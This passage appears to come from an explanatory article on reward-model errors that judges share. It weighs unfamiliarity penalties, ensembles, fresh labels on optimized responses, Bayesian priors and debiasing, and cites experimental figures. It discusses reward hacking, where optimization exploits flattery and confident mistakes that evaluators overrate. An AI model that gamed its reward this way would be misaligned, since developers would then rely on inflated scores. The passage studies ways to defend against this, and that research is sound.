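Some shared errors occur mainly in responses unlike the training data, and a penalty on unfamiliar responses can guard against those errors even if no one has identified them. In the refugee example, location 1 was rare in the records, so a strong enough penalty on rare assignments would have kept everyone at location 2. The penalty would not have prevented the mistake in the dosage example, because doses near 1 were as common in the data as any others. An analyst could find that mistake by comparing predictions with outcomes at the highest doses.

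The experimental evidence is also mixed, as the tests of Yu and colleagues' caution penalty showed. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports that single reward networks in a simple artificial environment gave mistakenly high rewards in unfamiliar situations. An ensemble of five lowered these rewards, and new agents trained on the ensemble performed at least as well as the original agents. This worked because the networks made different mistakes in those situations. But flattery and confident mistakes are common in ordinary text, so a response like C may look familiar.

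### Fresh labels on optimized responses

New judgments of C from a source without the shared error would average 0. If their noise had a standard deviation of 1, about 95% of them would fall below A's posterior mean of 1.60. Another reward model from the same training process would probably also score C near 3.5.

The new judgments have to cover responses from the optimized model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality. This holds even if the true reward of every test response is known, because the optimized model writes different responses from those in the test. Judging the optimized model's responses and measuring features that the correction did not target are together enough to distinguish these outcomes. None of the 30 published corrections they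 reviewed was published with this evidence.

Fresh labels contain errors too. Suppose a developer estimates each reward model's error by subtracting a new label from its score. Any noise in the label then appears in every model's estimated error, exactly as a shared error would. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* solves this with two labels whose errors η₁ and η₂ are independent of each other and of the model's error. If all the errors average zero, the average of

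(model's error − η₁) × (model's error − η₂)

is the variance of the model's error, because every other term averages zero.

Independent labels are hard to find. The paper compared two checking models from different families. Their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor measure of quality on those prompts. On math problems with known answers, the answers could replace one of the checking models. Even then, a useful bound on the error would have required about 100,000 pairs of responses, and the paper had only 80.

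If people supply the labels, their own biases limit how accurate the labels can be. Someone swayed by flattery will overrate C again, however many fresh responses they judge.

### A prior that includes systematic error

Bayesian statistics can also handle errors that are not independent noise. Suppose a developer believes that 5% of responses share an error of 3.5 and the rest do not have it. A score of 3.5 is rare for a response without the error but typical for a worthless response with it. By Bayes's theorem, C has a 94% chance of having the error, and its posterior mean falls from 3.21 to 0.2. A's posterior mean falls only to 1.33, so the developer picks A.

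The result depends on how common the developer thinks such errors are. If the developer assumes a rate of 1 in 1,000, C's posterior mean is 2.5 and C ranks first again. Making a general allowance for systematic error doesn't help either. If the developer adds the same variance s² to every response's error, the posterior means of A and C become 2/(1.25 + s²) and 3.5/(1.09 + s²), and C stays ahead for every s. The prior has to specify which responses are likely to have the error, and Armstrong and Demski disagreed about whether designers could supply that knowledge.

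Some biases in reward models can be measured and reduced. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five style biases and measures them with simple quantities such as the number of characters and paragraphs. Fein and colleagues removed the length direction, which cut the average correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. On math problems with 64 candidate answers each, this raised accuracy only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

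The evidence for learning unknown shared errors from the scores is weaker. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* tested CARE, a method that models hidden influences common to several judges. Choosing among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems, CARE picked a correct answer 9.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the plain average of five reward models. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement gave 10.8%. All these differences could be due to chance. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates, so every rule failed on most of the problems it could have gotten right. The language model that wrote the answers was very weak, with only 3% of its answers correct, and a test with a stronger model might detect differences that this one could not.
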